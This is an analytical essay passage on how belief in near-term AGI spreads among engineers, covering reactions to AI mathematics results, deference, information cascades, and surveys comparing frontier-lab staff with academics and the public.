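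Two days after the release, Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) began to collect signed responses from mathematicians. Xiaolei Wu looked at the section on group theory and found almost all of the field's major open problems. Wu had expected this, "but maybe something like one year later". Tim Santens had considered one of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) described a profession split between excitement and alarm, but mathematicians mostly disagreed about what the results would do to mathematics, not about whether AI had become good at it.

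Almost no one who reacted to the proofs had checked them. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood "just about any" of them. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on one of the problems, the unique games conjecture, and found the paper on it impossible to read without AI help. Mathematicians still had good reason to believe most of the results, because many came with proofs that a computer could verify and specialists were bound to examine the rest. If OpenAI had published hundreds of false results, it would soon have been caught. A result can therefore change people's minds before they have checked it, as long as they know that someone can check it.

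Other details an engineer would want were harder to check. Henry Wilton complained in the same collection that OpenAI had not explained how it chose the problems or how often its attempts failed. Leech and colleagues say about 4,000 problems were attempted, which makes the success rate about 9%, compared with 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the papers.

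The reactions are vivid but narrower than belief in AGI, since most of the mathematicians wrote about their own subject, its students and its future, and few gave a date for anything. Wu's remark implies a timeline for mathematics that was about a year too long. People with strong feelings were also more likely to write in. Mark Hagen later drew up a questionnaire to get a fuller picture, but said in *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (Hagen, 2026) that it was "definitely" not a rigorous survey. A reader replied that proper statistics on mathematicians' opinions would be more useful.

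The change began before October. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* had reported that publicly available models were proving minor theorems useful to mathematicians. Some experts already considered First Proof, a test of AI on research-level problems, a turning point. Mathematicians who had used such models were probably less surprised in October than those who had not.

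### Statements, results and products

People generally seem to respond more to systems they can use and results someone can check than to a company's claims. Researchers' forecast dates for HLMI barely changed during six years of announcements and headlines, then moved 13 years earlier once anyone could talk to a capable model. Programmers changed their minds when agents began to finish projects for them. Greenblatt studied Anthropic's forecast and rejected it, but changed his view in response to measurements of what models could do.

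Belief sometimes moves before the public can use a model. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, recalls that o3's scores shocked people in December 2024 and that the eventual release was underwhelming by comparison. ARC Prize had tested the model, so people had more than the company's word, but they were impressed without having used it. The Metaculus probability of human-level AI rose steeply in the first half of 2022, when Google and DeepMind described two powerful models, PaLM and Gato, that the public could not use. Bond yields also began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a typical release. Andrews and Farboodi note that outside experts sometimes had early access, though hints from the companies could have had the same effect.

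Figures that only the company can produce sometimes move belief too, at least for a while. When Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it published a graph from its internal index of AI ability, in which the model seemed to make six months of progress in three. Wiblin found it the most shocking graph in hundreds of pages, since AGI would arrive twice as fast if that pace continued. Two months later, Anthropic's next model was back on the old trend. Wiblin concluded that Mythos had probably jumped ahead because it was unusually large.

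The personal accounts may also understate the influence of statements. Writers who publicly explain a change of mind have more reason to mention proofs and measurements than to admit that a confident chief executive swayed them. People may not even notice this influence, particularly if they have heard the same prediction many times.

A better test would be to ask the same engineers the same question before an announcement, after it, and again once they could use the product. The 13 days between Google's announcement of Gemini 4 Argon and its public release would have suited such a survey, but nobody appears to have run one. The results would have been hard to interpret anyway, because OpenAI published its 372 mathematics papers in the middle of that period.

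## How belief passes from person to person

Engineers get much of what they believe about AGI from other people. A developer who never watches a chief executive's speech may still hear about it from a colleague, a podcast or a forwarded post. A colleague who has tested the company's new model for a week gives the developer much better evidence than one who is repeating a podcast, though both may sound equally sure.

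### Four routes

There are four main routes by which a belief about AGI can reach an engineer. Each should leave traces that a researcher could look for:

- **Using a model.** These engineers can name tasks the model did or failed to do. Their belief should change when they get access to the model, not when the company announces it.
- **Examining an argument.** They can restate the argument, point to its weakest step and say what would refute it. If someone shows that a premise is false, their belief should weaken.
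- **Deferring to a trusted person.** They can give a name. Their estimate should be close to that person's and move when it moves, even if they have learned nothing else.
- **Copying the people around them.** They often can't say where the belief came from. It should resemble the beliefs of their colleagues and friends, and drift when they change jobs or move to another city.

Most changes of mind probably have several causes. Dwarkesh Patel moved his forecast to an earlier date because of an argument about AI research, METR's assessment and months of debate, and even he would find it hard to say how much each contributed.

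A single essay can also spread belief in several ways. In February 2026 the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer published an essay about how capable the newest models had become, and it reportedly drew more than 80 million views. Shumer urged people to try the tools, so some readers may have formed a view from their own use. Others may have trusted Shumer, or taken the essay seriously because everyone they knew was sharing it. The view count doesn't show how many readers agreed, and many technology workers wrote posts criticising the essay.

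The labs can influence engineers by all four routes, but copying depends on them only at the start. Once a few well-connected people are convinced, their friends can pick up the belief without paying any attention to a lab.

### What reading an argument does

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) reports a small experiment with 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academic researchers. Each expert rated nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", then read one of four short passages and rated the statements again. One passage came from *Situational Awareness*, an essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that AGI could arrive within a few years. Two others contained warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI.

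None of the passages had a statistically significant effect, although opinions moved slightly towards more concern about AI. This is weak evidence that arguments don't persuade experts. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so it could detect only a large effect. Reading took less than five minutes, and most of the statements were about danger rather than dates. Some readers had clearly examined what they read and rejected it. One compared forecasts based on growing computing power to the idea that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons would be as intelligent as a person.

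Many of the experts were unfamiliar with the standard arguments about AI safety. Of Field's respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well. Even the alignment problem, the challenge of getting AI systems to pursue human values reliably, was unknown or known only by name to 33%.

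AI safety researchers knew these ideas much better. They were also more inclined to think that existing methods could produce AGI, averaging 3.57 on a five-point agreement scale, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. The group had at most about ten people, most of whom had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge. Their answers would look the same whether they had found the arguments convincing, absorbed the group's opinions along with its vocabulary, or applied to the fellowship because they already held those opinions.

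### Deference that looks like reasoning

People can also defer to someone while believing that they have examined an argument. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* was posted in October 2022 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The post suggests that few people who state a timeline have worked it out for themselves, and that "all our knowledge about timelines stems from the same (e.g.) ten people". It offers no data for this suspicion.

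One reader took the point further in the comments. When someone gives technical reasons for thinking AGI is ten years away, listeners may think the reasons convinced them when they mainly trusted the speaker. The reasons are also a selection, and listeners usually don't know whether the speaker would have mentioned counterarguments, or why they ended up talking to this person rather than a sceptic. An engineer in an office full of believers might hear twenty good arguments for AGI by 2030 and none against it, judge each one fairly, and still end up overconfident.

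People learn most of what they know from other people's arguments, but by the forum's definition, adopting an argument because it is persuasive is not deference. The distinction matters most when the argument turns out to be flawed. If an engineer learns that its main premise is false, has no other reason to expect AGI soon and still keeps the same timeline, the engineer was probably relying on the speaker rather than the argument.

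Another reader recalled hearing more than a dozen people predict in 2018 that AI would soon reach a certain level of ability. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were predicting it, and a couple added that those people had heard it from Demis Hassabis. The prediction came true about a year later, though almost none of the people who passed it on could explain the reasons for it. The story is one person's memory, told four years later, and the reader had forgotten which ability it was. It still shows how a lab leader's opinion can reach people who have never heard the leader speak, and who may take it for the general view of well-informed people.

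A third reader described the reverse of deference, "anti-deference", in which people reject a view because of who holds it. If Gary Marcus argues that today's systems can't lead to AGI, people who distrust him may come to expect AGI even sooner. Anti-deference can also make engineers more skeptical of AGI, if they dismiss every statement from OpenAI because OpenAI made it.

### Whom people named in 2022

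In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, a related site about reasoning and AI, took the post's survey about whom they relied on for timelines. Each could name up to three people or sources. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, had estimated when AGI might arrive by comparing the computing power of AI with that of the brain. The next most common answers were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky.

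None of these people ran a frontier lab, which is some evidence against the idea that people who follow AI closely get their timelines from chief executives. But Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI at the time, and Christiano had worked there earlier. Cotra's estimate also depended on results showing how much AI had improved as developers used more computing power, and the labs had produced many of those results.

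Anyone who saw the survey could answer it, so it doesn't represent even the users of the two sites, let alone engineers. It asked respondents for names, but not for their reasons or how much weight they gave each name. The number of people who named themselves may also be too high, because both communities admire independent thinking. One respondent admitted afterwards that a view that had felt independent came largely from hearing Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates repeated.

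Respondents answered the survey a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nobody appears to have repeated it since. The results are best read as a record of one small community at that time.

### Counting one opinion several times

When people hide whose opinion they are relying on, their listeners can easily count one opinion several times. This is the same mistake as treating a model's announcement and its release as separate evidence. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within ten years, hears three colleagues each say it is very likely, and doubles the odds each time. The engineer's estimate rises to 67%. If all three colleagues got their view from the same podcast, the engineer should have doubled the odds only once, to 33%.

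Two people can raise each other's confidence without any new evidence. An engineer hears a colleague's estimate and moves towards an earlier date. The colleague later hears that the engineer now expects AGI sooner and becomes more confident too, taking this as independent confirmation even though the colleague's own estimate prompted the change.

The EA Forum post recommends that people who state an AGI timeline also name whoever they got it from. For example, someone might say they simply trust Cotra because she has thought about the question most. A listener who hears three people name Cotra then knows to count her opinion only once. One reader of the post had asked for such names in conversation, but most people had not answered.

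Another commenter proposed an experiment on deference. Researchers would ask people for an estimate on a question about AI, show them an estimate from an expert or a layperson, and then ask again. This would measure how much people adjust their estimates for each kind of source, and whether they adjust more than they should. Using a lab leader's estimate would test directly whether engineers give it extra weight.

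### How a hundred believers can rest on two

Economists have modelled information cascades, in which people copy earlier choices and ignore what they know themselves. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that sensible people who are all trying to be right can fall into one. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) give a particularly simple version of the model in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*.

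Imagine engineers deciding, one after another, whether to leave their jobs for a frontier lab. Joining is the right choice if AGI is near and the wrong one if it isn't, and at the start both are equally likely. Each engineer has a private hint, perhaps from using a model at work, that is right 70% of the time. Everyone can see what earlier engineers chose, but not their hints. The decisions then go as follows:

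1. The first engineer follows their own hint, so everyone else can work out what it was.
2. The second engineer makes the same choice if their hint agrees. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out, and the undecided engineer follows their own. In both cases the choice reveals the hint.
3. If the first two engineers chose the same thing, the third copies them even with a hint against it, because two hints outweigh one. The third choice therefore reveals nothing. The fourth engineer is in the same position as the third and copies too, and so does everyone after that.
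4. If the first two chose differently, their hints cancel out and the third engineer starts afresh, as if nobody had chosen yet.

The first two hints are both right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). They disagree the other 42% of the time, and the process starts again with the next two people. The chance that a run is wrong is therefore 9/(49 + 9), or about 15.5%. In the original 1992 version, undecided people toss a coin instead of following their own hint, which makes their choices less informative and raises the chance of a wrong run to about 24.7%.

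Copying makes sense for each engineer, who would be wrong 30% of the time alone, but the group never learns the hints of those who copy. If a hundred engineers shared their hints and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. In the cascade, only about three and a half engineers on average act on their own hints before the copying starts. A hundred people may join the labs because of the first two hints, when nobody would have joined if those two had pointed the other way.

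Outsiders who don't realise this will read far too much into the number of engineers who join. Someone who saw the first ten engineers all join, and treated each choice as independent evidence, would be 99.98% sure that AGI was near. The right figure is 84.5%, the same as after the first two.

### Where the model fits belief in AGI

The model fits best when people have few options and see what others do without learning why, as with changing jobs. A graduate student who sees half of the class leave for AI companies doesn't know how many expect AGI soon and how many want the salary.

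The cascade model fits forecasts less well than yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to join a lab. A forecaster who moves from 30% to 35% shows others a small change in what they know, which a yes or no can't do. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that if people's choices respond to even slight differences in their beliefs, cascades don't form and the group eventually learns the truth. People who reduce their forecasts to "AGI by 2030" or "not in my lifetime" hide those differences, which brings back some of the risk of a cascade.

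Cascades are also fragile. After two matching hints in favour of joining, the odds that AGI is near are 49 to 9, or about 5.4 to 1. Suppose everyone then sees a public report, itself right 70% of the time, that points the other way. The odds fall to about 2.3 to 1. An engineer whose own hint is also negative is then undecided and follows that hint, so the copying stops. A single report, no more reliable than one person's hint, can therefore end a cascade of a hundred people. New models, test scores and failures appear every few weeks, so a mistaken cascade about AGI is unlikely to last for years.

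Sudden changes of mood, such as programmers' swing from gloom to excitement in late 2025, are consistent with this fragility. But many of those programmers had tried the new coding agents themselves, and might have changed their minds just as quickly without copying anyone.

The assumption of independent hints is harder to defend. Engineers who have read the same announcement and used the same model share much of their evidence. If that evidence is misleading, they can all be wrong even if they discuss it openly.

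People may also conform for reasons unrelated to information. Bikhchandani and colleagues list punishment of dissenters, the practical benefits of making the same choice as others, and a wish to fit in. Such conformity tends to grow stronger as more people join, so it should survive bad news that would end a cascade. A researcher could look for the difference after a disappointing release. A sharp fall in engineers' confidence would suggest a cascade, while social pressure would be a more likely explanation if their confidence barely changed, unless they had good evidence of their own.

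### Conversion at OpenAI

People at OpenAI have described coming to believe in AGI as an experience that staff go through together. *Taking the AGI pill*, by Carrigan, quotes Sam Altman's account in Keach Hagey's biography *The Optimist*. Altman recalled a time when "almost no one believed in AGI" and said the world was going through "a process that most of the people here have gone through". He described that process as "really grappling with this" and called it hard, exciting and terrifying.

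In Altman's account, people who grapple with AGI end up believing in it. But someone who grappled with it and decided it was far away would be less likely to work at OpenAI, so Altman would seldom meet them there. Altman also leads the company whose staff he is describing, and his account makes doubt look like an early stage that others will leave behind. Carrigan wants sociologists to study the process as something that happens to people, rather than as another dispute in the cultural politics of technology.

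Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office, according to Tech Policy Press. Mind Matters quotes a more cautious report, in which he "is said to have led" them at team meetings. Fortune (2025) reports that Sutskever told the team in 2023 that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI, to protect the scientists from governments that wanted the technology. Fortune's source was *Empire of AI*, a book by the journalist Karen Hao based on interviews with about 90 current and former employees.

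The bunker story is better supported. According to Al-Sibai's *OpenAI’s Top Scientist Wanted to “Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI”*, a researcher at the meeting told it to Hao, and two other attendees confirmed it. The researcher also told Hao that a group including Sutskever believed AGI would bring about "a rapture".

Al-Sibai takes the exchange as a sign of how confident OpenAI's leaders were. The researcher's interruption to ask "the bunker?" also shows that not everyone shared Sutskever's picture of the future. A chant is even harder to interpret. Some of the staff may have meant it, some may have found it funny, and others may have joined in because their chief scientist was leading it. A newcomer would have had trouble telling them apart and might have concluded that everyone else was certain.

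### San Francisco

Jasmine Sun, who writes about the culture of Silicon Valley, describes her work as interviewing AI researchers and "eavesdropping at SF house parties". Qureshi interviewed her in June 2026 for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Sun said that in hour-long, off-the-record conversations, she had asked researchers at frontier labs what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, had no idea, because they expected AI to eliminate a great many jobs within a few years.

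Such agreement could come from seeing the same systems up close or from talking mostly to one another. The interviewer said people in AI often live together, read the same books and go to the same parties, and Sun thought this insularity was a large part of why they misjudge what the public wants. It might also lead them to overestimate how many people have independently reached their conclusions about AGI.

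A joke about a "permanent underclass" shows how an idea can change what people do even if few believe it. The joke is that once AI does most of the work, anyone who doesn't own part of a frontier lab will be poor for good, and so will their children. Sun thinks most people who repeat it don't mean it literally. Yet many young workers told her they had looked for jobs at AI labs because they feared ending up in that position. A friend studying for a doctorate at Berkeley told her that about half of their year group were leaving early to join the labs.

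A job at an AI lab is good insurance even for someone who sees only a 10% chance that AGI will create an underclass, especially since the job pays very well. Friends who see them take it may assume they think the chance is much higher. If enough people take lab jobs for this reason, a community can look convinced of AGI while most of its members have serious doubts.

Status affects what people are willing to say. Among start-ups and venture capitalists, according to Sun, "doomer" is an insult for people who want to slow AI down. It is less of an insult inside the labs, where many researchers worry about catastrophe themselves. Among journalists, people who take the risk of human extinction seriously get mocked. An engineer who mainly wanted to fit in would therefore express different opinions in each group, and might eventually believe them.

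Sun knows the community well, but her reporting is testimony rather than a measurement of it. She chose whom to talk to, some were friends, and nobody else can check the off-the-record conversations. Her subjects were mostly lab researchers and people close to them, so her reporting is weak evidence about people such as a developer at a bank in another city. People can also expect mass unemployment without expecting AGI.

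For their first five years or so, she said, the labs aimed their messages mainly at investors and at the researchers they wanted to hire. An executive who cared little about AI safety might have pretended to care because the best researchers cared about it. If executives chose their words about AGI in the same way, some announcements repeated what engineers already believed, which complicates the idea that companies' statements shape those beliefs.

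## Why people inside the labs believe more than people outside

Staff at the frontier labs and researchers at universities can read the same company announcements on the same day. If the two groups expect different things, something other than the announcements must explain the difference. Comparing them is a useful test of the premise that the labs' announcements and results cause engineers' belief in AGI, but it can't refute that premise, because the same announcement might shift both groups' beliefs from different starting points.

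### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with the 25 researchers, out of 182 invited, who agreed to talk about AI that could take over AI research. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and took place in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI), and four used to work at one. Nine were academics (three professors, a postdoctoral researcher and five doctoral students). The others were two researchers at other large technology companies, a startup founder and two people at nonprofits.

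The lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. One said that a model that is really good at coding "is almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine learning research and development). The academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance. Former lab staff had mixed views. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) also reports that, of the 21 interviewees who gave a clear answer about the path, 12 expected present trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers.

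Opinion did not divide neatly between lab staff and outsiders. One professor said of automating a doctoral student's work, "I don't see any obstacle". Sixteen of the 25 interviewees expressed technical doubts about explosive growth at some point. Only 14 interviewees had never worked at a lab, so at least two of the doubters were current or former lab staff.

The study has several weaknesses, most of which Field and colleagues acknowledge. They found participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", approaching people who had spoken or published at workshops on self-improving models, and using personal contacts and recommendations, so the sample was not random. Academics who publish on self-improving AI probably take it more seriously than their colleagues, so the real gap may be wider. Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, and nobody checked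 whether a second reader would have found the same ones. For the charts that compare the groups, the team had Claude, Anthropic's model, classify each person's position.

The groups are also very small. If six of the seven lab researchers and four of the nine academics had seen a clear path, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for measuring the gap. They are only an approximate guide to belief in AGI, since someone could expect AI to take over AI research and still doubt that it will be able to do most other jobs.

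### Forecasts from AI companies and elsewhere

A much larger survey found almost no gap. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 researchers on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, in scenarios like those the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had used. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The average answers were:

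| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company employees and policy researchers | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The public considered rapid progress more likely than the AI experts did. Views also varied much more within the groups than between them. The middle half of the AI experts gave the rapid scenario probabilities from 5% to 20%.

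Karger and colleagues grouped company employees with policy researchers, which could hide a difference between the two. If the policy researchers had given rapid progress an average probability of 14%, as the economists did, the company employees would have averaged about 18%. Even if the policy researchers had averaged only 5%, the employees would have averaged about 26%, so the typical employee in this sample can't have been confident of rapid progress.

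But the sample included people from well-funded startups and companies that build tools with AI models, as well as frontier-lab staff. The researchers sent about 2,200 invitations to company employees and got 27 usable participants, or just over 1%. The survey took eight hours on average, so even at $100 an hour it may have missed the busiest people at the labs. The rapid scenario also requires robots that can help in any home or factory. A researcher who expected AI to automate AI research by 2028 but thought robots would take much longer might reasonably have chosen "moderate". Participants' written explanations suggest that some did think this way. When participants departed from the scenarios, they most often assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

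The survey had no separate group of academic computer scientists, who would be the best comparison for lab researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did, and it answered a shorter version in February 2026. The median computer scientist gave rapid progress a 15% chance, while the median among industry and policy experts was 23%. The interviews showed a difference in the same direction, but the two groups' answers on the panel overlapped heavily. Of the 76 industry experts who had completed the panel's first three surveys, only 20 worked for one of five leading AI companies.

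### Anthropic's poll of its staff

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gave internal data on how AI was speeding up the company's research. Will Depue, a former OpenAI researcher, responded by calling for the labs to poll their staff. Four months later Anthropic published such a poll. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. The poll had 1,334 participants, according to *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

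This gap is far larger than the one Karger and colleagues found, but the questions were very different. AI could make one great discovery without robots or competence at most jobs, so an employee could expect that without expecting AGI. The poll also compared staff with the public rather than with academics, who might have agreed with Anthropic's staff on some questions. Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Staff and the public seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and less about the consequences.

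Anthropic's earlier internal surveys covered how staff were using its models and what the models could already do. It asked 132 engineers and researchers how they used Claude, and 16 staff members about the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on those 16 answers when it judged that the model could not easily do the work of its entry-level researchers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published a poll of their staff's expectations, and no lab appears to have published its staff's estimates of when AGI will arrive.

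### What insiders see

Lab staff may expect more because they have better evidence. A former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that the main cause was "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". The researcher said that people inside remember the objections of two or four years ago and have watched them turn out to be false.

By Anthropic's own figures, its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter in 2026 as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Someone who works like this every day has good reason to expect AI to take over more of the job. University researchers could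 only guess at these figures until Anthropic published them.

People can still misjudge what they see. In a 2025 experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR, which ran the experiment, surveyed people about AI at work the following year. Respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, but METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group (METR, 2026). METR suspects this was because its staff remembered the earlier experiment. Lab staff could be overestimating the benefits of AI as the programmers did, though the tools have improved enormously since the experiment. Wilmers and colleagues also found, without relying on anyone's impressions, that the same employees produced more after they adopted new AI tools.

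Early access to models can explain only part of a large gap between the AGI timelines of lab staff and outsiders. If lab staff see each model six months before outsiders do, and both groups expect the same rate of progress, their timelines should differ by about six months. A difference of ten years would mean that the groups also interpret the evidence differently.

Chinese companies may be a counterexample. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there generally thought an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies were "very application oriented". Engineers at those companies also watch models improve from the inside, so if the professor is right, close contact with progress is not enough to make people expect an intelligence explosion, and the culture of Silicon Valley must matter too. But this is one person's impression of a huge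 industry in 2025.

### Who joins the labs

The labs would have a larger share of believers than universities even if working at a lab changed nobody's mind. Suppose 20% of young researchers expect AGI soon, and they are six times as likely as the others to join a lab. Then 60% of the recruits will already be believers when they start.

Lab researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs. This selection effect is weaker because high salaries, large research budgets and the fear of ending up in a "permanent underclass" can also attract people who seriously doubt AGI. After joining, doubters may tire of the subject and leave, which would make the remaining staff look more convinced. But some believers leave because they are frightened, as Jacob Coxon did.

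### Leaders and shares

Every lab researcher interviewed reported regular discussions about AI improving itself, and some said their leaders encouraged these discussions. One was impressed that leaders "talk openly" about the dangers and raised them without prompting. Another said that people at work join in even if they "are not believers in AGI". Encouraging people to discuss an idea is different from pressing them to accept it, but an engineer who hears the case for automated AI research every week, from people who decide on promotions, may find it harder to dismiss than an academic who hears it once a year.

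This explanation is hard to test with interviews. Staff notice what their leaders say but can't easily tell how much it shaped their own views. Leaders may also be repeating concerns that their researchers raised first.

Companies and their staff both have a financial reason to expect great things. The more sceptical interviewees told Field and colleagues that labs have an incentive to exaggerate because they answer to investors. Critics said much the same of *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published while it was preparing to go public. 龙's *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that some thought the company was exaggerating AI's dangers to win regulation that would hold back its competitors. It also quotes Ethan Mollick, who wrote the history of Moore's law, as saying that people in a lab rarely all think alike, since they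 include marketers and lawyers as well as researchers and people who sincerely fear for the future.

A company's reason to exaggerate in public doesn't show what its engineers privately think. The interviews were anonymous, so participants had little to gain from promoting their employers. But they might have persuaded themselves. An engineer whose savings are mostly in company shares has a strong reason to want the company's predictions to be true, and so may examine the evidence less critically.

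Many staff expect bad outcomes for themselves as well as good ones. Of the 25 interviewees, 20 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. By August 2026, 1,224 lab employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the appeal for government help with this risk. These fears count somewhat against wishful thinking as the main explanation. But warnings can also advertise how powerful a product is, and Field notes that OpenAI and Anthropic formally endorsed the statement, so their employees could sign it without defying them.

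### What academics can say

The gap might also exist because academics believe or admit less than the evidence supports. One professor told Field and colleagues that scepticism is "like a cultural thing in academia", where people who don't criticise an idea seem not to know enough about it. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher had the impression that academics feared losing funding if they discussed the subject.

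These remarks could mean that academics privately expect AGI soon but keep quiet, in which case the gap is smaller than it looks, or that they have never thought much about it because nobody around them does. Another doctoral student said most AI researchers don't "even think about this problem", which fits the second explanation better. An anonymous survey could measure how far academics' private forecasts differ from what they tell colleagues.

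Academic reviewers who remember the AI winters also have good reason to be sceptical and to demand more evidence than an investor would. This norm of scepticism may be weakening. In 2026 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, held a workshop on recursive self-improvement.

### The founders believed first

Belief in AGI also led people to found the labs that now make the announcements. DeepMind is the clearest case. Shane Legg, who founded it in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had titled his 2008 doctoral thesis *Machine Super Intelligence*. At the end of 2009 he wrote on his blog that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He had worked for Ben Goertzel and suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to him. In August 2010 Hassabis gave a talk on using neuroscience to build AGI at the Singularity Summit, a conference for people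 interested in superhuman AI. DeepMind's first famous result, a program that learned to play Atari video games from screen images, came more than three years later.

OpenAI's founders also took the possibility of AGI seriously enough to act on it before their lab had produced anything, though they didn't claim it was close. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That May he suggested to Elon Musk that if someone was going to develop such AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI said in its opening announcement that December that it was "hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach".

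OpenAI is weaker evidence than DeepMind that belief came before results. By 2015 its founders had seen neural networks win image-recognition contests and Google buy DeepMind. OpenAI had no results of its own yet, but other companies' results had probably strengthened its founders' belief. Each step in this history seems to have led to the next. Legg and Hassabis believed in AGI and founded DeepMind. DeepMind's results and its sale to Google alarmed Altman and Musk, who helped to found OpenAI. OpenAI's work then influenced many more engineers.

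Belief alone did not produce results. Webmind, the company where Legg worked for Goertzel, also aimed to build a thinking machine, but it collapsed in 2001. Few people now remember the believers whose companies failed, so the founders of successful labs can look more prophetic than believers in general were. The founders' history also can't explain why an engineer who joined OpenAI in 2026 expects AGI.

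### How to separate the causes

Announcements and belief in AGI can rise together because announcements persuade engineers, or because a new model leads to both. The founders' history suggests a third possibility, that people who already believe in AGI start or join labs and then help produce the labs' results and announcements.

A single poll can't distinguish between these, however large it is. Researchers would need to ask the same people when they accept a job at a lab, a year later, and again after they leave. The five explanations predict different answers:

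| Explanation | On accepting the job | After a year | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Already much higher than their peers' | Little change | Little change |
| Private experience | Similar to their peers' | Higher, especially when an unreleased model is far ahead of public ones | Still high at first |
| Leaders' encouragement | Similar to their peers' | Higher, most of all in teams whose leaders discuss AGI | Drifts back |
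| Financial interest | Higher once the offer includes shares | Higher for people with more shares | Lower after they sell |
| Academic norms | Low in public, higher in private | Public answers rise to match private ones | Falls again in public if they return to a university |

Everyone's expectations may change during the year, so the study would also need a comparison group. People who narrowly missed getting a job at the lab would be ideal, since they had similar skills and also wanted to join. Suppose recruits put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 50% on average when they accept the job and 60% a year later, while the rejected applicants go from 50% to 57%. Working at the lab would then account for about three points of the recruits' ten-point rise. If university researchers had averaged 20% at the start, the 30-point gap between them and the applicants would reflect who applies.

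Nobody appears to have run such a study. Anthropic could begin one by repeating its October questions with new recruits, and other labs could do the same. Employees would need to trust that their managers could not see individual answers.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found nearly the opposite of this gap in *Inventing Accuracy*, a 1990 book about the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. The people who designed and tested the systems knew how many assumptions lay behind the official accuracy figures, and were fairly uncertain about them. Officials who relied on the missiles but had not produced the figures were much more confident. People who opposed the missiles or favoured rival weapons were highly uncertain. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough" because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research dips in the middle.

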